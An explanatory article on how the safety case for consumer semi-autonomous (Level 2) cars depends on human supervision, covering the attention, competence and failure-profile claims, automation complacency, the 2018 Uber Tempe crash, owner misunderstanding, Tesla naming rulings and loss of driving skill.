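# Failure modes that the safety case for a consumer semi-autonomous car must cover

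## How human supervision is used to argue that an imperfect automated car is safe

A semi-autonomous car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself while a person in the driver's seat watches the road and steps in when the car makes a mistake. This kind of automation is common in newer, more expensive cars. It makes errors that would cause crashes if nobody intervened, so the case for its safety depends largely on the person watching.

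The usual terms come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), in which the engineering standards body SAE International sorts driving automation into numbered levels. Level 2 features control both steering and speed for sustained periods while a human supervises at all times. Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, says a car has a Level 2 feature if it can follow its lane around a curve while adjusting its speed to the vehicle ahead. These features usually combine lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a safe gap.

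Level 2 sets no upper limit on what the automation can do. Some Level 2 features turn at junctions and stop for red lights, and people in the industry informally call these "Level 2+". Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, points out that a car could cross a continent without any intervention and still be Level 2, provided its manufacturer intends a human to supervise it. A Level 4 car needs no human driver. A buyer can therefore learn from the label who must watch the road, but very little about how good the automation is.

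Koopman calls the person in the driver's seat a supervisor, because overseeing automation is a different job from driving. A Level 2 feature isn't required to warn the supervisor when something is going wrong, so the supervisor has to notice the problem unaided and act before it becomes a crash.

Every such feature also has an operational design domain, or domain for short, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its designers meant it to work. A domain might be well-marked motorways in daylight, or it might include city streets and rain.

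A manufacturer or test programme can argue that its car is safe in a safety case, which Koopman (2025) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. Because the argument is specific to that application and environment, someone has to make it again when the same software moves from a prototype with a professional in the seat, on a route that engineers have mapped, to a family car on an unfamiliar road.

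### Three claims about the supervisor and the car

Developers of automated vehicles test them extensively on public roads, among people who have no say in the matter. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, set out what a credible safety case for such testing has to establish. Their starting point is that the automation will sometimes fail. An automation failure, in this sense, is any behaviour that will cause harm unless the supervisor intervenes, and it includes simply not reacting to a hazard. The supervisory safety argument holds that the car is safe enough anyway, because a human will catch these failures. It depends on three claims:

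- The attention claim: the supervisor is alert and able to respond to a failure in time.
- The competence claim: having responded, the supervisor handles the failure correctly.
- The failure-profile claim: the kinds of failure, and how often they occur, are ones that a person can effectively supervise.

All three claims have to hold. For example, a supervisor who sees the danger at once but swerves into oncoming traffic satisfies only the attention claim.

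The attention claim depends largely on perception-response time, the interval between when a person could perceive a situation and when they start to act. Koopman puts this at a fraction of a second at best, but it varies widely between people and settings, and can reach tens of seconds in a complex situation that calls for thought. A car at 45 mph covers 66 feet per second, so it travels 330 feet before a supervisor who needs five seconds starts to brake or steer. Koopman estimates that a drive can go from normal to a fatal crash in roughly five or ten seconds, while a person whose mind has wandered can easily need tens of seconds to work out what is happening.

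Taking over from automation in an emergency differs from ordinary driving. The supervisor has to recognise what the car is doing wrong, choose a correction and carry it out accurately, perhaps after months in which the car did most of the steering. Competence at this is easier to take for granted, since every supervisor has presumably driven a car before.

The failure-profile claim concerns the machine, and Koopman separates the machine's limitations from its misbehaviours. A limitation is a predictable boundary that the supervisor understands. If a feature never attempts to detect traffic lights, drivers learn this quickly and handle the lights themselves. Problems arise when the boundary is obscure. An ordinary owner would struggle to understand that a car recognises vertical traffic lights but not horizontal ones, or to judge when haze has become fog. Koopman argues that a car that stops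 at most traffic lights may be more dangerous than one that stops at none, because the driver of the second car knows that stopping is always their job.

The car may swerve, accelerate hard or brake too suddenly for an ordinary driver to compensate. If the misbehaviour is extreme enough, even a professional cannot correct it. Koopman regards such misbehaviours as design defects and objects to blaming the supervisor. In the safety case, they are failures that no amount of attention or training can correct.

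### The arithmetic of a supervised car

Koopman and Osyk treat the person and the vehicle as a single combined system. The failures that other road users experience include the product of two quantities: how often the automation fails, and how often the supervisor does not manage to prevent the harm. For a given distance:

harmful failures per mile = automation failure rate × miss probability

The miss probability is the chance that the supervisor fails to prevent harm from an automation failure. It depends on L, the chance that the supervisor responds too late or never, which the attention claim covers, and W, the chance that a timely response is the wrong one, which the competence claim covers. The miss probability is then L + (1 − L) × W. If L is 2% and W is 5%, for example, it is 6.9%, and it would still be 5% if the supervisor's attention were perfect.

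The formula implies that better automation can make a car more dangerous if the supervisor comes to trust it and misses a larger share of its failures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the automation fails once in 1,000 miles and the supervisor misses 1 failure in 10,000. The car then has one harmful failure in 10 million miles. If engineers improve the automation so that it fails once in 10,000 miles, but the supervisor now misses 1 failure in 100, the car has one harmful failure in a million miles, which is ten times the earlier rate.

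If the failure rate falls by a factor of ten, the miss probability can rise by up to a factor of ten, in this example from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, before the car becomes less safe than it was before the improvement.

The invented figures, if anything, overstate how reliable the supervisor would be. At an average of 50 mph, one failure in 1,000 miles is one in 20 hours of driving, and catching 9,999 out of 10,000 failures that occur so rarely would be remarkable. One failure in 10,000 miles is one in 200 hours, which is more than six months for a person who drives an hour a day.

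A single miss probability also averages over very different kinds of failure. Supervisors may catch nearly every late stop at a junction but hardly any sudden swerves. A fuller calculation multiplies the rate of each kind of failure by its own miss probability and adds the results. If 1 failure in 200 is too abrupt for anyone to correct, the overall miss probability cannot fall below 0.5%, however good the supervisors are. In the first car of the example, those failures alone would cause harm once every 200,000 miles. The failure-profile claim therefore needs evidence about the kinds of failure as well as their number.

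### Why people supervise good automation badly

The example assumed that a supervisor becomes less reliable as the automation improves. Koopman and Osyk treat this as a central difficulty in their argument. They say that human ability varies nonlinearly with the failure rate, and that the supervisor's task gets harder as the automation matures.

Human supervision can fail through automation complacency, a decline in watchfulness after automation has worked well for some time. According to Koopman, it has been known since around 1950 that tedious work wears down anyone's attention, including that of people trained for the job. His hypothetical example is a car whose maker advertises that it stops at stop signs. If it stops at only half of them, its supervisor will be ready to brake at every sign or will switch the feature off. If it stops at 999 in a row, hardly anyone will be ready to brake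 when it drives through the thousandth.

According to Koopman, a supervisor's trust builds up separately for each thing the car does. A supervisor may watch closely at motorway exits, where the lane centring has struggled before, but pay no attention at red lights, which the car has recognised a hundred times in a row. When a trusted capability fails, the supervisor will take longer to notice and respond, and will respond less accurately. Koopman doubts that a bold-type warning in the manual makes much difference, since the supervisor has learned the opposite from using the car every day.

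Level 2, or partial, automation relies on humans to carry out a sustained monitoring task, according to *Is partially automated driving a bad idea*, an analysis of video from a Tesla Model S in Autopilot mode on open roads.

*Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which seven participants acted as safety drivers, supervising an automated car over 25 laps of an urban route in Sydney. An infrared camera recorded the direction of each person's head, while the car's sensors located nearby vehicles and pedestrians. The researchers compared the two to estimate how many of these road users the person had looked towards at a busy T-junction. They classed 10 of the 25 cases as low attention and 15 as regular, and observed that attention gradually declined as participants grew used to the technology.

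The decline fits the theory, but the 10 in 25 is a weaker finding than it sounds. The study used a clustering method that groups cases by similarity, so "low" means low compared with the other laps, not below a danger threshold. The camera also tracked heads, not eyes. Nobody in the study had to catch a real failure, so it did not measure the probability of missing one.

The way that attention and failure rate interact can be pictured as five regions of supervisability, running from very poor automation to nearly perfect automation:

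1. The automation fails dangerously every few seconds. A supervisor should end the test and ask for more development, and such a car has no business on a public road.
2. The automation fails fairly often but works most of the time. The supervisor tends to stay alert, because another failure is likely within seconds or minutes. The main risks are a poor response and, eventually, fatigue.
3. The automation fails infrequently. The supervisor is prone to lose focus and then respond late or wrongly. This is the "valley of degraded supervision".
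4. The automation fails very infrequently and detects most of its own failures. Even a fairly disengaged person can cope, given enough warning. This is roughly the idea behind Level 3, in which the car drives and prompts the person to take over when it needs help.
5. The automation essentially never fails. The supervisor is there in case this belief turns out to be mistaken, and it is hard to know how well he or she would do.

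As failures become rarer, a human supervisor probably becomes more likely to miss each one. The danger is greatest at intermediate failure rates, where failures are frequent enough to hurt people but too rare to keep the supervisor ready for them. When failures are rarer still, the total risk falls despite the supervisor's poor performance. On pessimistic assumptions about human attention, a supervised car with an intermediate failure rate is less safe than an ordinary car with an ordinary driver.

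The curves behind this picture are hypothetical, so they don't show the mileage at which a particular car enters or leaves the valley. They still give a reason for concern about advanced Level 2 features. These features can be reliable enough to make the driver supervising them less attentive, but they are not required to give the advance warning that makes very reliable automation manageable.

A test programme needs to make its rules for supervisors stricter as it enters the valley, even though a manager who sees the failure rate dropping may want to relax them.

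### What a test programme can control

A company that tests prototypes employs its supervisors and owns its cars, so it has many ways to keep the miss probability low. SAE's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020), also known as J3018, collects advice for these programmes and draws on an industry consortium's best practice for selecting, training and overseeing test drivers. It recommends that managers explain the organisation's rules to testers and tell them about any hardware or software update that changes how the car performs. Novices should work alongside experienced testers to learn the right reactions, and testers should report unexpected behaviour consistently so that engineers can trace its cause. Nobody should adjust the driving software during a test until a qualified person has judged the risk acceptable.

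SAE recommends far more training for test drivers than an ordinary driving licence requires. Gardner Web's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*, a trade-press summary, lists classroom teaching on defensive driving, situational awareness and the technology itself, followed by practice on simulators, closed tracks and public roads. Drivers who supervise early prototypes should also learn emergency handling and evasive driving. SAE recommends two people in each car, so that one can watch the road while the other enters data, and each can keep the other attentive.

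SAE's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026) set up a procedure for approved examiners to test fallback test drivers and certify their skill level. Employers can ask for the certificate when hiring.

TRL's *SMLL Abridged Safety Case for automated public road trials London* covers other controls, including the operational design domain, staff selection and training, route selection and assessment, and an incident response plan. A programme can also limit shift lengths, film its supervisors and have them inspect each car before it leaves the depot.

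Selection and training support the competence claim, while shift limits, monitoring and a second person in the car support the attention claim. Approved routes and inspections support the failure-profile claim because they limit the automation to conditions its engineers have studied.

### The Tempe crash

A programme can have most of these controls and still fail. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in detail in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

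The car was on its second loop of an established test route, travelling at 45 mph. Its system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. The system determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe, not prevent it, and to rely on the operator instead.

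About 6 seconds before the crash, the operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, and she kept looking there until about 1 second before the crash. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Records from the streaming service showed that a television programme had been playing on her account throughout the trip.

On paper, Uber had a supervised test programme much like the one SAE describes. The operator had completed three weeks of training, followed by refresher classes, and had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode. She had no reprimands on her record and had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Company policy prohibited phone use at the wheel, on pain of dismissal, limited driving to 10 hours, and required a break after 4.5 hours at most. She had had time to sleep for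 seven hours after her previous shift, and she inspected the car before setting off. The NTSB ruled out her licensing, experience, knowledge of the system, impairment and fatigue as factors, along with the car's mechanical condition.

A camera in the car pointed at the operator. Uber told investigators that managers checked the footage at random, but it could not document how often, and the NTSB concluded that they rarely did. Uber had also removed the second person from its cars. According to Fortune (2019), it did so less than five months before the crash, while other companies, such as Cruise, still used two. The NTSB found that this change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard. It also found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency or developed effective measures against it.

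The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because both companies considered the two systems incompatible. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The factory braking alone avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real benefit may have been smaller.

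Of the three claims, the one about attention failed in Tempe. The pedestrian was in plain view for the full 5.6 seconds, starting from about 350 feet away. A person could have caught the failure, since the NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or lessen the impact. The operator's competence mattered little because her inattention left her no time to use it.

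The NTSB described the Uber operator's prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Streaming a television show from the start of the drive may have been a choice rather than a gradual drift of attention, but the distinction matters little for the safety case. Uber had forbidden the behaviour, had a camera that could record it, and did not stop it. A rule lowers the miss probability only if someone enforces it. After the crash, Uber began to monitor operators' attentiveness in real time and put a second person back in the car.

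### What changes when the car is sold

Koopman and Osyk wrote their argument for test programmes, but they note that a similar approach could be used to analyse potential safety issues in high-capability semi-autonomous production vehicles. The three claims and the formula transfer easily enough, because a person still watches, the automation sometimes fails, and other road users bear the consequences. Koopman observes that a Level 4 prototype with a safety driver is hard to tell from a Level 2 car with a supervisor in practice. However, most of the evidence for the claims does not transfer, because it came from the employer's controls.

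The manufacturer of a consumer car does not select who buys it. Training is limited to what the buyer learned at the time of purchase, and Koopman adds that someone who rents the car or borrows it from a friend does not get even that. Drivers have no maximum shift, no compulsory breaks and no colleague in the next seat. Owners decide where to drive and when to have the car serviced, and they will not lose their jobs for watching television at the wheel.

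*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that the law and common morality expect people supervising semi-autonomous cars to be constantly vigilant, while existing rules require little training and don't clearly define the supervisor's role. It adds that this role developed through the marketing of the cars, with little prior legal, ethical or design deliberation.

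Professionals who supervise prototypes can draw on guidance for test programmes, but that guidance was never meant for owners, who do very similar work. SAE's testing guidance excludes Level 1 and Level 2 features and the performance of vehicles after production. The UK government's code of practice for automated vehicle trials was not written for testing driver assistance systems either.

A production car can have some advantages over Uber's test car in Tempe. SAE's taxonomy allows crash avoidance features in vehicles with automation at any level, so a production car can keep the kind of emergency braking that was switched off in Tempe. Its software can refuse to engage outside its domain. It can also have a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors and software to estimate whether the supervisor is attentive, then warns the person or restricts the feature if not. A good system would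 monitor the supervisor throughout every trip, which Uber's managers did not do. But Koopman notes that Level 2 does not require a driver monitoring system, and how much protection one provides depends on what it can detect and how the car responds.

A safety case for a consumer car must replace each test-programme control that consumer use lacks, or show that the car is safe without it. Koopman argues that a safety case for an autonomous system is incomplete until it addresses who or what prevents misuse, and who or what handles a departure from the intended environment. In a test programme, the employer largely does both. Six hazards arise in consumer use, where the employer no longer fills these roles, and each undermines at least one of the three claims.

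| Hazard in consumer use | Test control that lapses | Claim under attack | How the hazard defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified supervisors | Selection, training, pairing with experienced testers | Competence, and to some extent attention | The supervisor does not know which failures to expect or how to correct them |
| Loss of skill | Refresher training | Competence | The supervisor responds in time but is out of practice |
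| Misuse through overreliance, distraction or impairment | Shift limits, phone bans, drug tests, a second person in the car | Attention; impairment also attacks competence | The supervisor notices the failure late or not at all |
| Evasion of driver monitoring | Oversight by managers, threat of dismissal | Attention | The car treats an inattentive supervisor as attentive |
| Poor maintenance | Fleet servicing, inspection before each trip | Failure profile | Worn or faulty parts cause failures that the designers did not count on |
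| Driving outside the domain | Approved routes | Failure profile | The automation meets conditions for which nobody designed it |

Poor maintenance and driving outside the domain mainly raise the automation failure rate, while the other four hazards mainly raise the miss probability. But the failure rate and the miss probability are not independent. An owner whose car has behaved well for a year on familiar roads has learned to trust it there. If a sensor then slips out of alignment, or the owner turns onto a road the car cannot handle, the car begins to fail in new ways after the owner has stopped watching for failures.

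## Drivers who were never qualified to supervise automation

To get a driving licence, a person has to show an examiner that they can steer, brake and judge traffic while controlling a car. A supervisor has to watch a machine drive, predict what it will do next and decide when to override it. Someone can drive well for decades without practising this. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues note in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* that traditional training and examination do not cover skills such as understanding how a system performs and managing transfers of control. They studied Level 3 automation, but the supervisor of a Level 2 car needs these skills at least as much, because the car may give no prompt to take over.

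### What a supervisor has to be able to do

A supervisor needs to know what the system cannot do. A driver who wrongly believes that the car slows down for sharp bends will wait for it to brake instead of braking. Such false beliefs undermine the attention claim as well as the competence claim, because people don't watch for failures they think are impossible.

Knowing which mode the car is in is just as important. Lane centring can switch off while cruise control stays on, and the car then holds its speed with nobody steering. In *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, describes an experiment it ran on 80 volunteers. They watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes-Benz E-Class, and half of them were first briefed on the dashboard icons. Nearly everyone could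 tell when cruise control had detected a vehicle ahead, but most people, briefed or not, struggled to understand what was happening when a vehicle ahead was still out of the system's range. Most of those without the briefing also had trouble identifying when lane centring was inactive. Many of those with the briefing could identify this but often couldn't explain why it had stopped, which would make it hard to predict the next time.

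Some failures come without warning, and the supervisor has to recognise them from the car's movement or the road ahead. This requires a sense of how the car behaves just before it fails, which professionals can develop on the job. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* cites a study of 26 safety drivers who had learned to steer or brake pre-emptively, take over early and rely heavily on informal knowledge from their peers. Most owners have no such colleagues to learn from, and a supervisor without that knowledge can be watching the road and still respond too late.

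A supervisor who notices a problem must still choose the right correction. If the car brakes hard for no reason on a busy motorway, the right response is usually to press the accelerator, but a startled driver may brake as well and make a rear-end collision more likely. Using the feature does not necessarily teach people what to do. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, argue that long periods without interacting with a system prevent people from acquiring expertise, separately from any skill they lose later. An owner may drive thousands of miles with the automation on and practise hardly any emergency interventions.

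### Who may be in the driver's seat

Buyers can at least ask a salesperson how the feature works, but the answer may be wrong. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) cites a study in which researchers in the Boston area interviewed salespeople for six car brands. Many gave inadequate or inaccurate descriptions of safety-critical systems.

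A second-hand buyer may never meet a dealer, and the previous owner may not have passed on the manual. People who rent or borrow a car may assume that its automation works like their own car's. Novice drivers are still learning to recognise hazards, and must also learn how the automation responds to them. Someone without a licence can usually switch the feature on too, since cars do not normally check for one.

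Other people have medical conditions that slow their reactions or could make them lose consciousness. *Opportunities and Challenges* describes a man who had a heart attack and relied on Tesla's Full Self-Driving to take him 13 miles to an emergency room. The paper treats this as a case in which the automation worked and his reliance on it was not misplaced. He may have had no better option, but nobody can count on a person having a heart attack to catch a failure, so a safety case cannot treat a drive like that as supervised.

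A small group of unqualified drivers can greatly increase the overall risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of a feature's users miss 2% of its failures, while the other 10%, who never learned to supervise it, miss 30%. If everyone drives the same distance, the overall miss probability is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30%, or 4.8%, and the unqualified 10% account for more than 60% of the missed failures. A manufacturer therefore needs evidence about its least capable users as well as its typical ones.

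### What owners believe about their cars

Even people who regularly use partial automation can misunderstand what it does. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of about 600 regular users, roughly 200 for each of three systems, none of which can replace a driver. The share who said they were comfortable treating their vehicle as fully self-driving was 53% for Cadillac's Super Cruise, 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

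The difference between 53% and 12% is too large for human nature alone to explain. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its television commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song. IIHS thinks that design and marketing probably contributed. But the owners also differed in age and sex. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, and most Super Cruise and Autopilot owners were men, while ProPILOT owners were more evenly mixed. The survey cannot separate the effects of design and marketing from those of who owned the cars.

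A driver may know the rule and choose to ignore it, so being comfortable doesn't prove that someone is misinformed. *Opportunities and Challenges* summarises interviews with 103 Tesla users, some of whom knowingly broke the rules, while others used the system in unsafe settings because they were inexperienced or the limits were unclear.

Many owners are also unsure what their car is doing. In the 2022 survey, around 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said the system had at some point switched off and would not restart. Some had confused a temporary suspension with a lockout, which is the penalty for ignoring repeated warnings.

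IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a later survey, which asked 1,260 regular users of Ford, General Motors, Nissan/Infiniti and Tesla systems what happens when the driver turns the wheel a little within the lane. Lane centring stays on in the Ford and Nissan systems but stops in the GM and Tesla systems, and a Tesla driver has to reactivate it. Owners tended to think that theirs stayed on, whichever system they had. A Tesla or GM owner who believes this could nudge the wheel to give a lorry more room, then let go when the system is no longer steering.

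### How training and experience change those beliefs

Surveys can show that a belief is common but not where it came from, so Singer and Jenness ran an experiment. They recruited 90 people who had never driven a car with a Level 2 feature and taught them to use Super Cruise in a Cadillac with its logos covered. Some were told the feature was called "DriveAssist" and got training that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Others were told it was called "AutonoDrive" and got training that stressed its capabilities and the work it saved. Each person read a guide, watched a video or rode along for a demonstration. Both versions of the training gave the important safety information, and neither contained anything false.

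After the training, 88 of the 90 knew that they had to watch the road and be ready to steer or brake at all times. They knew much less about what the car could do. The AutonoDrive participants were more confident than the DriveAssist participants that it would avoid a collision in all eight scenarios the researchers described, including one with a deer walking towards the lane. Depending on the type of training, 80% to 100% of DriveAssist participants correctly answered that Super Cruise does not respond to vehicles beside or behind the car, compared with 27% to 80% of AutonoDrive participants.

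Participants then drove about 31 miles on a quiet motorway and answered many of the same questions again. Driving the car made some of their beliefs less accurate. Across 18 driving situations, wherever either group's answers changed significantly, people had become more confident in the car. Among DriveAssist participants, who had received the more cautious training, the share who wrongly thought the car would slow down for a tight curve if the set speed was too high rose from 27% to 62%.

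Partway through the drive, the feature handed control back with a beep and a flashing red light but no advance notice. Drivers who had seen a live demonstration were the least likely to respond promptly. They had also kept their hands and feet off the controls more than the other drivers. Yet they rated their training as more useful, so a manufacturer that chose its training by customer satisfaction would have picked the demonstration.

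The experiment may give too favourable a picture of the public. Singer and Jenness accepted only people who had held a licence for at least three years, drove at least three days a week, and had no recent major violations or medical conditions that could impair their driving. A researcher also sat next to them. But the drive lasted only about 35 minutes, and longer use might correct some of the mistakes.

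There is some evidence that using a system corrects drivers' mistaken beliefs about it. Singer and Jenness describe a simulator study by Beggiato and Krems (2013), in which 51 people read an accurate, incomplete or incorrect description of adaptive cruise control and then used it three times over six weeks. Their beliefs became more accurate. But in a later study, 15 people drove a real car with adaptive cruise control ten times over two months, and they tended to forget limitations they had learned about in training but never met on the road. Experience seems to correct drivers' beliefs about everyday situations while their knowledge of rare ones fades. This is a serious problem because a supervisor's job is largely to handle rare situations.

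### Names, advertising and the California case

Many people form a view of a feature before they use it. *What's In A Name?* (2018), a survey by the American motoring association AAA, found that 40% of Americans expected that systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist could drive the car by themselves.

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) compared system names in a telephone survey of 2,005 US drivers. Each person heard two of five names, without the car brands, and judged whether various activities would be safe while the system was on. IIHS reported that 48% of those asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for the other names, including Super Cruise, the only one of the five systems designed for hands-free driving. Six per cent thought it would be safe to nap with "Autopilot" on, compared with 3% for the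 other names.

The survey gave respondents only a name, so it measured first impressions that an owner might later revise. Tesla said its own research had produced completely different results, according to Digital Trends. The AutonoDrive experiment is stronger evidence because all participants used the same car. Global Fleet Management reports that 45% of AutonoDrive participants said the system would make them more comfortable using a handheld phone, compared with 13% of DriveAssist participants. However, the two versions also differed in wording, pictures and tone of voice, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the name.

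California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) took Tesla to an administrative court over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and a statement that the system could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". A judge heard the case in July 2025 and concluded that Tesla's use of the terms was misleading and broke state law. The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) reports that the department adopted those findings in December but reduced the penalties. It put the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence permanently on hold and gave the company 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days.

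Tesla complied and kept both licences. It stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla also sued to reverse the ruling and regain the right to use the old names.

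Buyers who sued Tesla separately have had less success. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that a federal appeals court ruled they could not proceed as a class, because they had no proof that they had all seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. They have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

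### Whether manuals and warnings are enough

Tesla maintains that its customers already know the limits. In its suit against the DMV, it wrote that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements that they do not make the vehicle autonomous". Its lawyers had cited the same disclosures in 2024, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024), and said that "capabilities" referred to what the cars would be able to do after future software updates. Canellas and Haga describe a similar response to the death of Walter Huang, an engineer whose Model X hit a motorway barrier in 2018. Tesla said that he knew Autopilot was not perfect and that the car had given him multiple warnings.

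This defence has some merit. Of Singer and Jenness's 90 participants, 88 understood that they had to keep watching, so drivers evidently can understand a clear instruction. But many of the same participants were wrong about what the car would do on a tight curve, which a supervisor also needs to know.

At a 2026 hearing on two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, NTSB vice chair Michael Graham said that some systems have a hard time detecting stationary objects. Manufacturers tell drivers this only in the owner's manual, he said, which many people don't read from cover to cover. Far more people have probably seen Ford's commercials. The Associated Press report on the hearing, carried by WDBO, adds that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy showed one in which a mother in the driver's seat pretended to conduct a symphony with her eyes closed.

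Even a careful reader may be unable to act on the manual's warnings. Koopman gives the example of a warning that a car "might not detect all traffic lights", which leaves the driver unsure which lights to worry about. Other limits depend on things nobody can measure from the driver's seat, such as whether the lane markings are too worn for the camera to detect.

Canellas and Haga see the same difficulty in SAE's definition of Level 2, which leaves the human to decide when to engage or disengage the automation. They argue that the driver is unlikely to know when, because many of the system's tasks are hidden and depend on one another. They compare the driver to a team member who has never seen the instructions, may have to finish the job without notice, and takes all the blame if the team fails.

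### What could be done about it

A manufacturer could make each new user complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before the feature will switch on. A useful quiz would ask about specific limits, because nearly all of Singer and Jenness's participants would have passed one that only asked whether they had to watch the road. The car would need to repeat the quiz, because people forget limits they don't encounter. The E-Class experiment suggests that a short briefing can teach people to read an icon but does less to help them understand why the system has stopped working. Koopman thinks supervisors also need routine practice in responding to the misbehaviours they should expect, which a touchscreen quiz can't provide.

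The car could also grant access to each driver separately, for example through a personal key or phone, so that the feature stays locked for a borrower. This comes closest to how a test programme chooses its supervisors. In the invented example above, excluding the unqualified tenth would cut the average miss probability among users from 4.8% to 2%. In practice, families share keys, one person can take the quiz for another, and a driver who passed last year may be unwell today.

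Licensing authorities could test supervision directly. Bazilinskyy and colleagues explored how in an experiment with eight expert assessors from CBR, the Dutch driving test authority. The assessors sat in the back of a car, facing a screen that showed the road ahead, while a professional driver hidden in the front imitated the automation, which they knew was simulated. The system was supposedly Level 3, so they didn't have to monitor the traffic, but they generally did. They took control 43 times without a request from the system, for instance when it left a gap large enough for other cars to cut in.

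The researchers propose a tiered test in which candidates must show that they can supervise actively before they may use a system that lets them disengage. They compare this to aviation, where pilots must master manual flight before they train on advanced autopilots. The proposal is sensible, but it is based on eight experts thinking aloud in a simulated system, and they may have been far more careful than ordinary drivers. A new test would also miss people who already have a licence, unless the authorities required them to take it. Systems also differ between manufacturers, so a candidate who learned on a Ford could still misunderstand how a Tesla's system works.

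It may be easier to design cars that ordinary people can supervise without special training. In its 2024 survey, IIHS showed owners a video of a pickup with a trailer weaving in and out of the next lane. Owners whose own systems stay on during small steering adjustments were 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. The design seemed to make people more prepared to act, regardless of how they thought their system worked. The survey measured stated intentions rather than behaviour, and the owners had chosen their own cars. However, each group included one hands-free system and one that requires hands on the wheel, so hands-free driving alone is unlikely to explain the result.

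Koopman would also have the car enforce any limit that is a matter of degree. If the car detects fog, alerts the driver and hands over control in an orderly way, the driver doesn't have to judge how thick the fog is. This works only for conditions the car can recognise. If the car fails to detect a stopped vehicle, it can't warn the driver, who then has to notice the vehicle and know that the car may not brake for it.

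## Loss of driving skill and errors in taking over

A driver who understands a car's automation well on the day of purchase may still supervise it badly two years later, because skills fade without practice and the car now does most of the driving. This can weaken two separate skills, driving by hand and intervening when the automated driving is going wrong.

### Why the two skills fade separately

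Driving by hand depends on fine judgements of how much to brake or steer, and when. Bainbridge (1983) wrote in *Ironies of Automation* that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how strongly to act and when. Her main subject was industrial plants, where an experienced operator could bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner made it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent a long time watching a machine may therefore have become a beginner again. The equivalent in a car would be a driver who steers too far, then has to steer back.

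An operator who is out of practice also has trouble telling why an industrial plant behaves oddly after they take over. The plant may have a fault, or the operator may have misjudged the correction. Bainbridge pointed out that people usually have to take over because something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual even though lack of practice has reduced it.

Intervening relies more on knowledge than manual driving does. The supervisor has to remember how this car tends to fail, recognise the start of a failure and choose the right control while the machine is still steering or braking. According to Bainbridge, people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they acquire this kind only by acting and seeing the result. Ordinary driving doesn't provide that practice. Someone who commutes in an old car and uses automation only at weekends may still steer very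 well but have almost no experience of correcting a machine.

As automation improves, interventions become even rarer and drivers get less practice. A driver who covers 10,000 automated miles a year would intervene ten times if the car needed it every 1,000 miles, but only once if engineers improved that to every 10,000 miles. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

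### New drivers

Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned their skills through manual control, and that later generations would not have those skills. Most of today's car owners likewise learned to drive without automation. A teenager whose first car steers itself may never become as skilled as older drivers were before they began relying on automation.

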